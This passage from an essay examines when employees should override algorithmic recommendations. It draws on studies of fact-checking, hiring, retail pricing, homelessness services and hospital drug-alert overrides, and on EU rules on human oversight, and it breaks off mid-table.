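Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with GPT-4o's estimates of the probability that each statement was true. Participants could search the web, but GPT-4o could not. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They got 73.5% right, about the same as if they had copied the AI (73.3%), but they and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. When the estimate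 was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy the AI.

In the second stage, 2,000 new participants tried out several rules, including the one that the first stage had predicted would be best.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimates | 74.7% |
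| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimates | 74.9% |

The best rule did about as well as predicted (75.1%). Once the AI had judged the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A(x) is nearly flat in the middle range because an estimate of 45% or 60% gives people little information. Dividing the cases also cut the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds, when they judged everything with the AI's help, to 16 seconds, when they judged only the uncertain cases without it (counting automated statements as zero).

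The participants' main fault was overconfidence. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants gave about the right weight to the AI's estimates but too much to their own information. This is more evidence against premise 4, and this rule addresses the problem by not requiring people to judge when they know better.

A lender that automates the decisions on which its system is most confident can miss errors its clerks would have corrected, because the system's confidence reflects only recorded information. If an applicant whose risk is scored at 95% phones to explain his circumstances, the score stays at 95% and no clerk sees his application. The number of errors missed this way depends on how often clerks have private information about the automated cases. Suppose the lender automates the 700 of its 1,000 weekly applications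 on which the system is most confident. These contain 28 of the week's 100 errors, and the 300 that go to clerks contain the other 72. If the 40 errors that clerks have the facts to correct are split in the same proportion, clerks can correct about 29 of them and will not see the other 11.

The clerks also can't act on hunches in those 700 cases. In the earlier example, clerks who used all 40 facts but also followed 100 worthless hunches ended the week with about 148 errors. If they follow hunches at the same rate in the 300 uncertain cases, they make about 28 such overrides and end the week with about 90 errors. That is fewer than the 100 errors the lender would have with no overrides, even though the clerks' judgment has not improved.

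### Recommendations only where people are unsure

An organisation can also leave every decision to its employees and change what the system recommends. A recommendation is useful only if it changes somebody's decision for the better. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) therefore propose designing the algorithm's recommendations only for the cases that people would not decide well on their own.

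They tested this in an online hiring game. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants, and could win a $2 bonus if a randomly chosen decision was right. They knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Everyone who applied for an engineering job was good, compared with 60% of applicants in sales and 40% in communications. All participants could see a chart of how job and personality type related to ability.

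A predictive algorithm recommends hiring a personality type if at least half of the people with it are good. The algorithm that McLaughlin and Spiess call complementary leaves the engineers out of this count. Suppose ten applicants have the same type. Four are engineers, all good, and two of the other six are good. Six of the ten are good, so the predictive algorithm recommends "hire", and a participant who follows it makes six correct decisions. Without the engineers, only two of six are good, so the complementary algorithm recommends "don't hire". A participant who hires the engineers anyway and follows the recommendation for everyone else makes eight correct decisions.

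In the experiment, the two algorithms gave different recommendations for only one of the five types. Participants were right 69.5% of the time without recommendations, 76.2% with the predictive algorithm and 81.6% with the complementary one. A perfectly rational person using either the job or the personality type alone would have been right 76% of the time, so participants gained much from combining the two only with the complementary algorithm. With two further versions, which gave no recommendation for some types, participants also did better than either they or the best algorithm could do alone.

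The complementary algorithm would do worse than the predictive one if people always obeyed it. It recommends rejecting some engineers who are certain to be good, and relies on the participant to override those recommendations. Many participants did, but the game made this easy, because the chart showed them exactly when their own information was decisive. Even so, 376 of the 961 participants who received recommendations got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and the benefits were clear only among those who answered every question correctly. A new clerk might well obey a recommendation that the designer expected her to override.

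An office would also have to find out which cases its employees already decide well. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest training the algorithm on past decisions that people made without help, so that it learns where they tend to be wrong and recommends the opposite in those cases. This assumes that people are more willing to change their minds in the cases they would otherwise get wrong. That was true in the hiring game, but the loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment resisted the AI's advice because they wrongly believed they had an advantage.

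### Blocking the overrides that look worst

Gating means letting an override take effect only if a rule or model classifies it as likely to help. Employees can then propose any override, and the organisation doesn't rely on them to know which ones are good.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and managers who specialise in a category, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it with a deeper discount. The managers follow trends that the algorithm's data may not show yet, but they always propose the same discount for every country, whereas the algorithm adjusts to local demand. The managers' overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

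The researchers ranked overrides by comparing the company's forecast profit margin at the manager's price with its forecast margin at the algorithm's price. In the first experiment, they took the worse half of the overrides, covering about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random selection of them for 15 days without telling the managers. Blocking raised prices by roughly a third and cut sales by 65%, but profit on these products rose by 237%. The percentage is so large partly because profit would have been small without blocking. If this group were split in half by predicted quality, one half would have made a profit and the other a loss, partly cancelling each other out.

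The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override in the treatment group. Among products with an approved override, profit fell by about 13%, which was within the range of chance. This average was unclear because it combined overrides of different predicted quality. Blocking the overrides that were predicted to be good reduced profit by 32%, while blocking the others raised it by about 10%, though this increase could also be chance. Allowing only the better half would therefore probably have earned more than allowing or blocking all of them.

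The gate's success is surprising because it uses the company's own demand forecasts, so an override based on information missing from those forecasts may look like a mistake. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the gate works because of the pricing algorithm's safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. The algorithm's forecasts sometimes favour a deeper discount than the limits allow. When an expert independently proposes that discount, the company has a reason to go beyond the limit. The expert's second opinion makes the bold price safer, and the gate is well suited to identifying such overrides.

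If a lender lets clerks approve only applicants whom the score nearly accepted, it will block approvals of lower-scoring applicants even when a phone call produced a good explanation. The lender could instead decide which overrides to allow based on how similar overrides have turned out, or on the type of case. For example, at the car-parts retailer that Kesavan and Kushwaha studied, allowing overrides only for growing products would have kept the profitable overrides.

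Any gate has to be fairly accurate. Suppose the clerks propose the same 40 good overrides and 100 worthless hunches as before, and the gate lets through 30 of the good ones. Each hunch that gets through adds almost 0.9 errors on average, so the gate must stop about two-thirds of the hunches just to do as well as a ban on overrides.

Employees may also change their behaviour once they know about the gate. Zalando's managers didn't know, so the experiments cannot show whether managers would have learned to propose discounts that would pass it, or stopped looking for good ones.

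### A budget of overrides

Some organisations can allow only a limited number of overrides, for example because each one takes up a scarce place in a housing programme or a supervisor's time. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, ask how an employee should use a fixed number of overrides over a series of cases. Even an override that would help may be a waste, because a later case might benefit more from it.

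Take the smallest interesting problem, with two cases and one override. In each case there is a half chance that overriding gains nothing. Otherwise it gains 4 or 36, with equal probability. The employee can see the gain in the current case but not in the next one. If she saves the override, she can use it on the last case whatever the gain is, so its expected value is

½ × 0 + ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 36 = 10.

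She should therefore override in the first case only if the gain is at least 10, which means using the override for a gain of 36 but not for a gain of 4. Her average gain is then 16.5 (¼ × 36 + ¾ × 10), compared with 15 if she overrides at the first opportunity.

The same reasoning applies to earlier cases. With three cases left, saving the override is worth 16.5, so that is her threshold. It drops to 10 with two cases left and to zero at the last one. If she has several overrides, the threshold is the value of the remaining cases with all of them minus the value with one fewer.

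Pokharel and colleagues prove that the overall size of the gains does not affect how often a person should override. If every gain in the example were a thousand times larger, the threshold would be too, and she would act in exactly the same cases. The frequency does depend on how unequal the gains are. If they were 18 and 22 instead of 4 and 36, the threshold would still be 10, but both gains would exceed it, so she should use the override in the first case half of the time instead of a quarter. Waiting is worthwhile when a few cases matter far more than the rest, as in intensive care.

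The employee in this model always knows how much an override would gain and never makes a harmful one, so a budget can only prevent good overrides. A budget may help with real employees by forcing them to pick their best overrides, but that depends on premise 4. Suppose the lender's clerks get 40 overrides a week. If they can tell their decisive facts from their hunches, they make the 40 good overrides and the week ends with 60 errors. If they can't, only about 11 of the 40 are good and there are about 114 errors, which is fewer than the 148 without a budget but more than if overrides were forbidden.

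A weekly limit on each clerk's overrides also creates an unfairness that the other rules mostly avoid. If two applicants call with the same good explanation, one on Monday and one on Friday, only the first may benefit because the clerk has no overrides left by Friday. A clerk who does have some left on Friday afternoon loses nothing by using them on weak cases.

Pokharel and colleagues compare their model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers had no algorithm to override, so the researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 facts about each household to recover the caseworkers' usual rule. They counted every placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override.

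The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Overrides were also more common in October, when the federal budget year begins, than in November, December or June. Caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter against the usual rule when more people had recently left transitional housing. About four more departures in a week were associated with 19% lower odds of such a placement.

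These patterns are descriptive. The caseworkers had no stated limit on overrides, and the records do not show how much any override helped. Pokharel and colleagues note that a household that waits over the weekend may arrive on Monday in worse shape, which could raise the number of unusual placements without any rationing. Some of the "overrides" may be ordinary decisions that a small decision tree failed to predict. One would expect caseworkers to use more housing when more was available, so this finding is consistent with the model but is only weak evidence for it.

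### Discretion by record

If a few judges improve on the algorithm and most do worse, the obvious policy is to let only those few override it, but they are hard to identify. Suppose each of an office's 100 clerks has made 100 overrides with known outcomes. Ten of the clerks are right 60% of the time. The other 90 are right half of the time, so if all errors are equally serious, their overrides neither help nor hurt. If the office gives discretion to anyone who got at least 60 right, about five of the ten skilled clerks will qualify, along with two or three of the others who were lucky.

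Even 100 known outcomes can take a long time to collect. Refusals never produce one, because the lender can't see whether a refused applicant would have repaid (the selective labels problem). A careful clerk might make only eight overrides a week, half of them approvals. She would need 25 weeks to make 100 approvals, and the lender would have to wait months longer to see who repaid. A clerk who overrides on every hunch builds up a record much faster.

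The lender can partly solve this by testing clerks before giving them discretion. During a trial period, it could act on a new clerk's approvals but only record her refusals, lending to those applicants as the system recommends, so that it learns the outcomes of both. The lender loses money whenever she was right to refuse, but the trial lets her build the record she needs to be given discretion, which she could not otherwise do.

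Comparing clerks' override records is fair only if they handle similar cases. A clerk who handles self-employed applicants may have more of the algorithm's errors to find than one who handles salaried applicants, and also more chances to be wrong. Random assignment of cases solves this problem, as it did for the judges, but many offices deliberately assign difficult cases to experienced staff. Applicants can also object to giving only some clerks discretion, because two people with identical circumstances may get different answers depending on whether their clerk is allowed to override. The office could reduce this problem by letting any clerk refer a case to a colleague who has discretion.

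Tailoring override rules to individual skill may improve accuracy only slightly. Agarwal and colleagues could predict which fact-checkers would do well from their answers to comprehension questions, their effort and their accuracy on the first few statements. But setting a different boundary between automated and human decisions for each skill group would hardly have improved predicted accuracy. People and the AI are about equally accurate at the boundary, so moving it a little for a better fact-checker has little effect on accuracy. This may not hold in offices where a few employees have much better private information than their colleagues, as when one loan officer knows every business in town.

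### The legal power to reverse a decision

All of these rules take some discretion away, and European law limits how much an organisation can remove. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able, "in any particular situation", to "disregard, override or reverse the output", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 14* guide adds that oversight should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and that overseers should be aware of the danger of relying on the system too much.

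These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law published that July, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as assessing creditworthiness, recruitment and the administration of justice, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although special rules apply to public authorities. A lender could therefore keep using an old scorecard for years without meeting Article 14.

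Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has since 2018 given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a loan is a standard example. A lender may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract or if the applicant explicitly consents. It must then let the applicant ask for a person to intervene, express a view and contest the decision. A lender does not necessarily avoid these duties by adding a clerk who always agrees with the algorithm. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

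A lender could therefore automate its confident cases if it meets these conditions and offers a real review on request. That would also recover some of the 11 decisive facts lost by dividing cases by confidence, since an applicant with a good explanation has a reason to ask for a review. Gates and budgets fit less well with Article 14, because a clerk cannot reverse an output when the software blocks the override or the clerk has none left. The lender could probably solve this by giving a supervisor the final say, since Article 14 concerns the people responsible for oversight and does not obviously require every clerk to be one of them. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that organisations must ensure that the people who oversee high-risk systems are competent, so choosing them by skill fits the law's aims. Zalando's discounts are not among the listed high-risk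 uses, so a retailer has much more freedom.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies like these and concluded that they require oversight people mostly cannot provide. People follow bad recommendations and override good ones. He also argues that the mandates do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and then blame front-line staff for the results. He proposes that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their planned oversight works. The public would then review the plan and decide whether to approve it.

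Much of the evidence on accuracy supports Green. Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm, and the fact-checkers would have done better to copy the AI whenever it was confident. But the power to reverse decisions may be worth having even if it does not make them more accurate on average. Someone refused a loan because of another person's debts needs to reach somebody who can look at the evidence, change the result and take responsibility for it. If nobody in the office has that authority, the applicant can only sue or wait for the lender to change the system.

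This accountability argument works only if the person in charge has the time, information and authority to disagree. If a lender gives a clerk twelve minutes per file and penalises her for every bad loan she approves against the system's advice, she is accountable in name only, and she is the person Green expects to take the blame. His demand for evidence is compatible with a right to human review. A lender could, for instance, test whether its reviewers catch planted errors and publish how often appeals succeed. It could also limit overrides to appeals and uncertain cases, where a second look is most likely to be useful, instead of asking clerks to second-guess the system all day.

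## Giving a reason for an override

Even a good override corrects only one case. If a clerk approves an applicant because he rang to explain a missed payment, the system will go on declining people like him unless it somehow receives the information she used. Premise 5 is that her reasons can supply that information, which is possible only if people give informative reasons. Hospitals have collected millions of reasons for overriding alerts, so there is plenty of evidence about whether people do.

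An explained override is one for which the organisation records the person's reason as well as her decision. The decision alone already tells the system that somebody disagreed with it. Let O stand for the override and R for the reason. The reason adds information only if it changes the probability of the outcome Y for someone who already knows the recorded information X and the fact that the clerk overrode:

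P(Y | X, O, R) ≠ P(Y | X, O).

"In hospital in March, has paid since" probably meets this condition. "Clerk approved" does not, because it is true of every approval.

### Four ways to record a reason

| Form | Example | What it captures | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu code | "New information from applicant" | The kind of reason, if the menu includes it | 2 seconds |
| Free text | "In hospital in March, has paid since" | The fact itself | 10 seconds |
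| Alternative action | A loan of $2,000 instead of $4,000 | What the clerk thinks is right, but not why | None |
| Spoken note | Forty words about the phone call | The fact, its context and how sure she is | 16 seconds |

The times are rough estimates based on typing at 40 words a minute and speaking at 150. Speaking is the fastest way to record a detailed reason, though a clerk may not want to dictate one in front of the applicant.

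People give different reasons for an override when they pick from a menu than when they type their own. *Coded entry versus free-text and alert overrides* (2010) compared two hospital prescribing systems that used the same database of drug interactions. One gave doctors a menu of reasons and the other gave them a text box. Over a year and 15,636 alerts, the reasons from the two systems matched in only 46% of cases. Doctors with a text box gave many reasons that were not on the menu, and they often explained why they thought an alert was inappropriate. They also worded "will monitor as recommended" in 209 different ways. This variation was a serious problem for software in 2010, but a language model can handle it with little difficulty.

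Free text isn't always clearer to readers. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, note that pharmacists often find prescribers' reasons ambiguous. In their test with 20 prescribers, a preset list of reasons produced more appropriate answers than a text box. A menu followed by an optional text box might therefore seem to combine the advantages of both.

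### Four million overrides in Saudi Arabia

Doctors at two hospitals in Riyadh chose their reasons for overriding medication alerts from a menu, and most of their choices were uninformative. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined the hospitals' alerts from June 2015 to December 2017. Doctors overrode 4,231,743 of them, or 95.2%. In 43.4% of the overrides they chose "physician approved override", and in 37.7% they chose the option for giving no reason.

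Only 0.3% of overrides included free text, and 68% of these entries were meaningless characters such as "S" or "CCCC". That leaves about one meaningful comment for every 1,000 overrides. Some of those comments, such as "allowed by doctor", added little, but others were informative. One explained that the patient had received all the prescriptions that day because he or she was struggling with refills that fell due at different times.

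The menu was much of the problem. Its options recorded who had approved, reviewed or addressed the order, and none described the patient, so even a conscientious doctor could not use it to explain why an alert was wrong. There were also far too many alerts. Almost 80% warned of a duplicate drug, and a doctor who made up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several. Spending ten seconds on a reason for every override would have taken about 380 hours a month, which is more than two full-time jobs.

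Most of the doctors seem to have had good reasons anyway. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides against the patients' records and judged 79.5% of them appropriate. The sample included rare alert types about as often as common ones. Weighting each type by its number of overrides gives about 87%, but this estimate is rough because the pharmacists checked fewer than 40 overrides of most types. Overrides of allergy alerts were the least often appropriate, at 62% for one type and 43% for another.

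The pharmacists could find these justifications in the electronic record, so many of the reasons were not private information, and a better alert could have used them. Their method may also have been unfair to doctors who relied on something a patient told them but did not write it down, since those doctors would have looked careless.

People who override a recommendation without explaining why often have a reason. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, all by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. In 80 cases the prescriber chose "other" and gave no explanation, but in 70 of those the patient's notes contained a possible reason, most often that the patient had taken the two drugs together before.

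### Angry comments and broken alerts

Free text was far more useful at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston. A student researcher there noticed by chance that some doctors' comments on alerts sounded frustrated. Nobody who could fix the alerts had been reading the comments. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) then examined whether the doctors were right.

The hospitals had 282 active rules for triggering these alerts, and 120 had received at least ten comments. For each of the 120, a reviewer read up to 50 comments and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. The reviewer called a rule broken if it had fired at least once contrary to its logic. By this standard, 62 rules were broken. Another 13 worked as written but did not account for something important in the chart. These 75 faulty rules made up 26.6% of all active rules.

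One of the faulty rules warned doctors when a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Doctors complained that the test had been done and was normal. The alert was firing whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. Repairing it cut the alerts from 977 a week to 474. Comments on another alert included "He is on beta blocker!" and "you are stupid". That alert recommended beta blockers to patients who already took the beta blocker carvedilol, because the drug database listed carvedilol under a different class.

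Reading every comment may be too much work for some hospitals, so Aaron and colleagues tested three ways to rank the 120 rules, aiming to put the faulty ones at the top.

- The simplest ranking used the number of comments per alert, on the theory that faulty rules attract more of them.
- Another used the share of a rule's comments that contained words or punctuation from a list of signs of annoyance.
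- The third used a naïve Bayes classifier. A reader labelled ten comments for each rule as worth investigating or not. The classifier learnt how much more often each word, or pair of neighbouring words, appeared in the comments worth investigating, and multiplied these ratios to judge the remaining comments. The ranking used the share of each rule's comments that it flagged.

| Ranking | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Chance that a faulty rule ranks above a sound one |
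|---|---|---|
| Comments per alert | 8 | 49% |
| Signs of annoyance | 16 | 72% |
| Naïve Bayes | 17 | 74% |

Counting comments did worse than chance, since twenty rules picked at random would include about 12 or 13 faulty ones. The list of annoyed words did nearly as well as the classifier and took much less work. These accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high, because the person who labelled the comments for the classifier also did the first review of the rules. The hospitals now send every comment to the team responsible for the alerts in a daily email, with the cranky ones highlighted, rather than relying on either method alone. This is manageable because the comments averaged only 25 characters and about 55 arrived a day.

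The Saudi and Boston results conflict less than they seem to, because the Saudi figure is a share of overrides and the Boston figure is a share of rules. A broken rule repeats the same mistake, so a few informative comments are enough to expose it. The potassium alert fired wrongly about 500 times a week. Even if doctors had written only one meaningful comment per 1,000 overrides, as in Riyadh, the hospital would have received one about every two weeks. But an applicant's phone call happens once, and if the clerk types only "S", nobody else in the office will learn what the applicant said. Premise 5 is therefore much safer for recurring faults in a system than for private information about one person.

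Reading the comments also takes little work now that language models can summarise them. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, doctors and other staff wrote 85,886 comments on alerts in a year. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, had GPT-4 and two physicians summarise the comments on eight alerts. Five experts, who did not know which summaries came from the model, rated GPT-4's as more complete than the physicians' (3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7) and about equally accurate. GPT-4 is far weaker than the models of 2026, so hospitals now have little excuse to leave comments unread.

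### Menus, timing and readers

A menu can fail because its options don't fit the decision. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues collected the menus of ten US health-care organisations in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2019). The menus contained 177 different reasons in total, and the number at each site ranged from 3 to 100. Half of the reasons, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", had nothing to do with drug interactions, often because a site used one menu for every type of alert. Prescribers still chose these reasons 84,911 times, or in about 4% of the overrides with a reason.

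An organisation could include impossible options in the menu of reasons to estimate how often people click without reading. Suppose the menu has ten options in random order, and two of them can never apply. If people choose one of those two in 4% of overrides, and careless people click on all ten equally often, then about 20% of the choices are careless.

Even a well-written menu of reasons won't help if people have to choose one too early. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert that recommended treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It appeared when a doctor opened the patient's chart, and the doctor had to accept it, postpone it or give a reason for overriding it before continuing. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts. In 89% of those overrides, the reason they chose was a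 promise to do something later, such as repeat the blood pressure measurement or talk to the patient. Many had probably not yet learnt anything from the patient that they could give as a reason. One complained in a comment about never having met the patient.

The doctors postponed another 14.6% of the alerts by choosing "remind me next visit", which required no justification. Samal and colleagues think some doctors may have used it to avoid giving a reason. The 98 free-text comments were more informative than the menu. In some, doctors wrote that the patient had previously had an allergic reaction to the recommended type of drug, had normal readings at home, or did not have kidney disease.

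Although the doctors rejected most of the alerts, they later placed orders in line with the recommendations for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% in a control group whose doctors saw no alerts. Many apparent overrides must therefore have been delays. A system that learnt from the clicks alone would have misclassified them as disagreement.

Who will read the reason also matters. Wright and colleagues list several purposes for collecting reasons: to document the decision in case of a malpractice claim, to inform the pharmacist, to make the prescriber think twice, and to improve the alerts. These purposes can conflict. A clerk who expects an auditor to read her reason may write something safe, like "in line with policy", when the people who maintain the system need to know that its data on self-employed applicants are out of date. Doctors at Partners wrote useful comments even though they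 knew of no reader, but mainly about alerts that were obviously wrong. People may need some sign that an explanation will lead to a repair before they report less obvious faults.

### True reasons and reasons made up afterwards

A person's stated reason is her true reason if it led to the decision, so that without it she would have followed the recommendation. Suppose a clerk declines an applicant because she dislikes his manner, then looks through the file and writes "only four months at current address". The note is accurate, but she would have declined him anyway. One way to detect this is to look at her other cases. If she regularly approves applicants who moved just as recently, the address probably wasn't her reason for declining him.

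For improving predictions, it matters most whether the fact a clerk gives as her reason is correct and predicts the outcome. Her sincerity doesn't guarantee this, since she can be sincerely mistaken, and a reason she made up can still include a useful fact. For judging the clerk, her actual motive also matters, especially if the law forbids acting on it.

Slight and colleagues compared stated reasons with medical records. When prescribers said that a patient had already tolerated a combination of drugs, the records supported them in 63 of 78 cases. Promises to monitor were much less reliable. Of 121 otherwise appropriate overrides with the reason "will monitor as recommended", only 43 (35.5%) led to the monitoring. Some of the other prescribers may have intended to monitor and forgotten, but a system that treated these reasons as facts would have wrongly counted 78 patients as monitored.

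This also makes it harder to say how many overrides are appropriate. In their review of 23 studies, Poly and colleagues found that the share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For drug-interaction alerts alone, it ranged from 0% to 95%, so the rate depends on the hospital, the alerts and the reviewers' criteria. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons for an override, and reviewers often accepted it. Slight and colleagues at first judged 68% of their 496 overrides appropriate, but the figure falls to 43% if prescribers must also have done what the override required.

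### Whether having to explain deters good overrides

Writing a reason takes effort, so some people will follow the recommendation just to avoid it. A busy clerk who knows a decisive fact may let a wrong recommendation stand. But the effort also stops careless overrides, and probably more of them than well-founded ones, because a fact learned from a phone call is easier to describe than a vague feeling.

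Experiments give the reply some support. Goodwin (2000) tested ways to help people adjust statistical forecasts for special events that the statistical method could not predict. People doing this tend to change reliable forecasts needlessly. Either requiring them to record a reason for each change or making the statistical forecast the default led them to use the forecasts better and made their own forecasts more accurate. Asking for an adjustment instead of a revised forecast helped less, which is some evidence against the proposal discussed earlier to ask people only how far the algorithm should adjust.

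Larger trials tested a similar requirement on doctors who prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections against medical guidelines. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a report on the pilot trial, describes how it worked. The software summarised the guideline and asked for a written justification, which other clinicians would see in the patient's record. If the doctor wrote nothing, the record stated that she had given no justification. She could cancel the prescription to avoid both the justification and this statement.

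The pilot found no significant effect, but it was too small to rule out a large one. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review that covers both trials, reports that the larger trial reduced inappropriate prescribing by 7 percentage points relative to the control group. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017) followed up with the clinics a year after the requirement to explain ended, in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* reports that inappropriate prescribing had risen from 6.1% to 10.2% in the clinics that had used the requirement and fallen from 14% to 12% in the control clinics. Much of the effect disappeared once doctors no longer had to explain their decisions, so it apparently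 did not come only from learning the guideline.

These figures cover only prescriptions that counted as inappropriate under the guidelines, and the software did not require a justification for patients with certain exempting chronic conditions. The trials are therefore good evidence that requiring an explanation deters bad overrides, but they provide little evidence about how many good ones it would deter.

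The lender's office can tolerate a surprising number of lost good overrides. In the earlier example of 40 good overrides and 100 worthless hunches a week, each good override removes one error and each hunch adds about 0.88 on average. If a requirement to explain deters a share g of the good overrides and a share h of the hunches, it reduces errors when

88h > 40g,

or when h is more than about 0.45g. The requirement could deter good overrides twice as often as hunches and still help slightly. If it stopped a tenth of the good overrides and half of the hunches, the week would end with about 108 errors instead of 148. But in an office with only 20 hunches a week, it would have to deter hunches more than twice as often as good overrides to be worthwhile. A requirement to explain is therefore most useful where people override too freely, and it may do harm where they already override too little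 for fear of blame.

The form of the required reason also matters. Choosing "physician approved override" takes a second and no thought, so it deters hardly anyone and provides no information for improving the system. Kentucky's bail judges needed to give only a few words, and they still often departed from the recommendation. Writing a sentence about the particular case takes more effort. A lender's clerk who overrides eight times a week has time to do this, but a doctor who dismisses dozens of duplicate-drug alerts a day does not. Her hospital should remove the bad alerts before requiring her to explain her overrides.

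Some good overrides rest on knowledge that people can't put into words. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient looks wrong before she can say what has changed. If every unexplained override were rejected, good ones like hers would be lost, or she would learn to invent a reason. *Clinicians’ Reasons for Non-Visit-Based, No-Infectious-Diagnosis-Documented Antibiotic Prescribing* treats failing to document an appropriate reason as functionally the same as prescribing inappropriately, for the purpose of controlling antibiotic use. That rule may work for antibiotics, but it would have misjudged many of the 80 unexplained overrides that Slight and colleagues checked. An organisation could instead offer "I can't explain it" as an option and follow up those cases separately to find out whose hunches are worth keeping.

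## How a system learns from overrides

Even a clear reason helps the next applicant only if someone acts on it. The second half of Premise 5 is therefore that the organisation can use people's reasons to improve the system.

Overrides of allergy alerts changed nothing at a university hospital in Alabama. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, found that prescribers there overrode 98.9% of 101,492 alerts in 2023. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the same drug before, usually after the allergy was already on record. The alerts did not use this information, and patients who set off any alerts set off 11 on average. The study counted doses, not reactions, so an earlier dose doesn't prove that the drug is safe, but it would probably be a useful input. A clinician quoted in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient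 Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* similarly wanted low blood pressure to stop setting off sepsis alerts once a doctor had noted that the patient's blood pressure is always low.

### From the log to the release

An organisation that wants to learn from overrides has to do five things.

1. Log the case, the recommendation, the action taken and the reason, and add the outcome later.
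2. Classify the override by its cause.
3. Choose what to change, if anything.
4. Test the change.
5. Release it and watch what happens.

The log has to preserve the data as it stood when the person decided. If a clerk corrects a false entry in an applicant's file and the log keeps only the corrected version, the system will seem to have declined an applicant with a clean record, and nobody will trace the decline to the false entry.

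The log should also record what the person did instead. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for learning from doctors' overrides, distinguishes rejecting a recommendation from modifying it. If a system recommends a loan of $4,000 and the clerk lends $3,000, the log shows that she thought the amount was too high and roughly by how much.

The outcome of a decision may not be known until much later. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a European public employment service, where counsellors could keep or replace an algorithm's assessment of a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment. The experiment ended in June 2020, but the researchers collected the outcomes in December 2021 because long-term unemployment meant a year or more without work.

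Classifying overrides matters because people can make the same click for many reasons. Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, sorted 200 comments on alerts at two US hospital groups, half from overrides and half from a feedback link. In 19% of the comments, staff wrote that the alert was wrong for the patient, and in 14% that it had gone to the wrong person. Another 12% contained facts that the system could not read, such as a verbal agreement, and 22% described ordinary exceptions. A language model can do much of this sorting. In the Vanderbilt study of override comments described earlier, Liu and colleagues told GPT-4 to group each alert's comments by reason and list a few examples of each. The examples make the grouping easier to check.

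The last two steps need care because a mistake in a system affects every case. Staff at one of the hospital groups that Rubins and colleagues studied temporarily set a drug-interaction alert to appear for every adult so that they could take a screenshot more easily, then released that version by accident. The alert appeared in 2,042 patient encounters in four hours, compared with about 1.5 a day after the repair. Complaints through the feedback link reached the team within minutes of the clinics' opening, well before reports through the ordinary help desk did.

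### Five types of override

Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types, each of which calls for a different change.

| Type | Why the doctor overrides | What should change |
|---|---|---|
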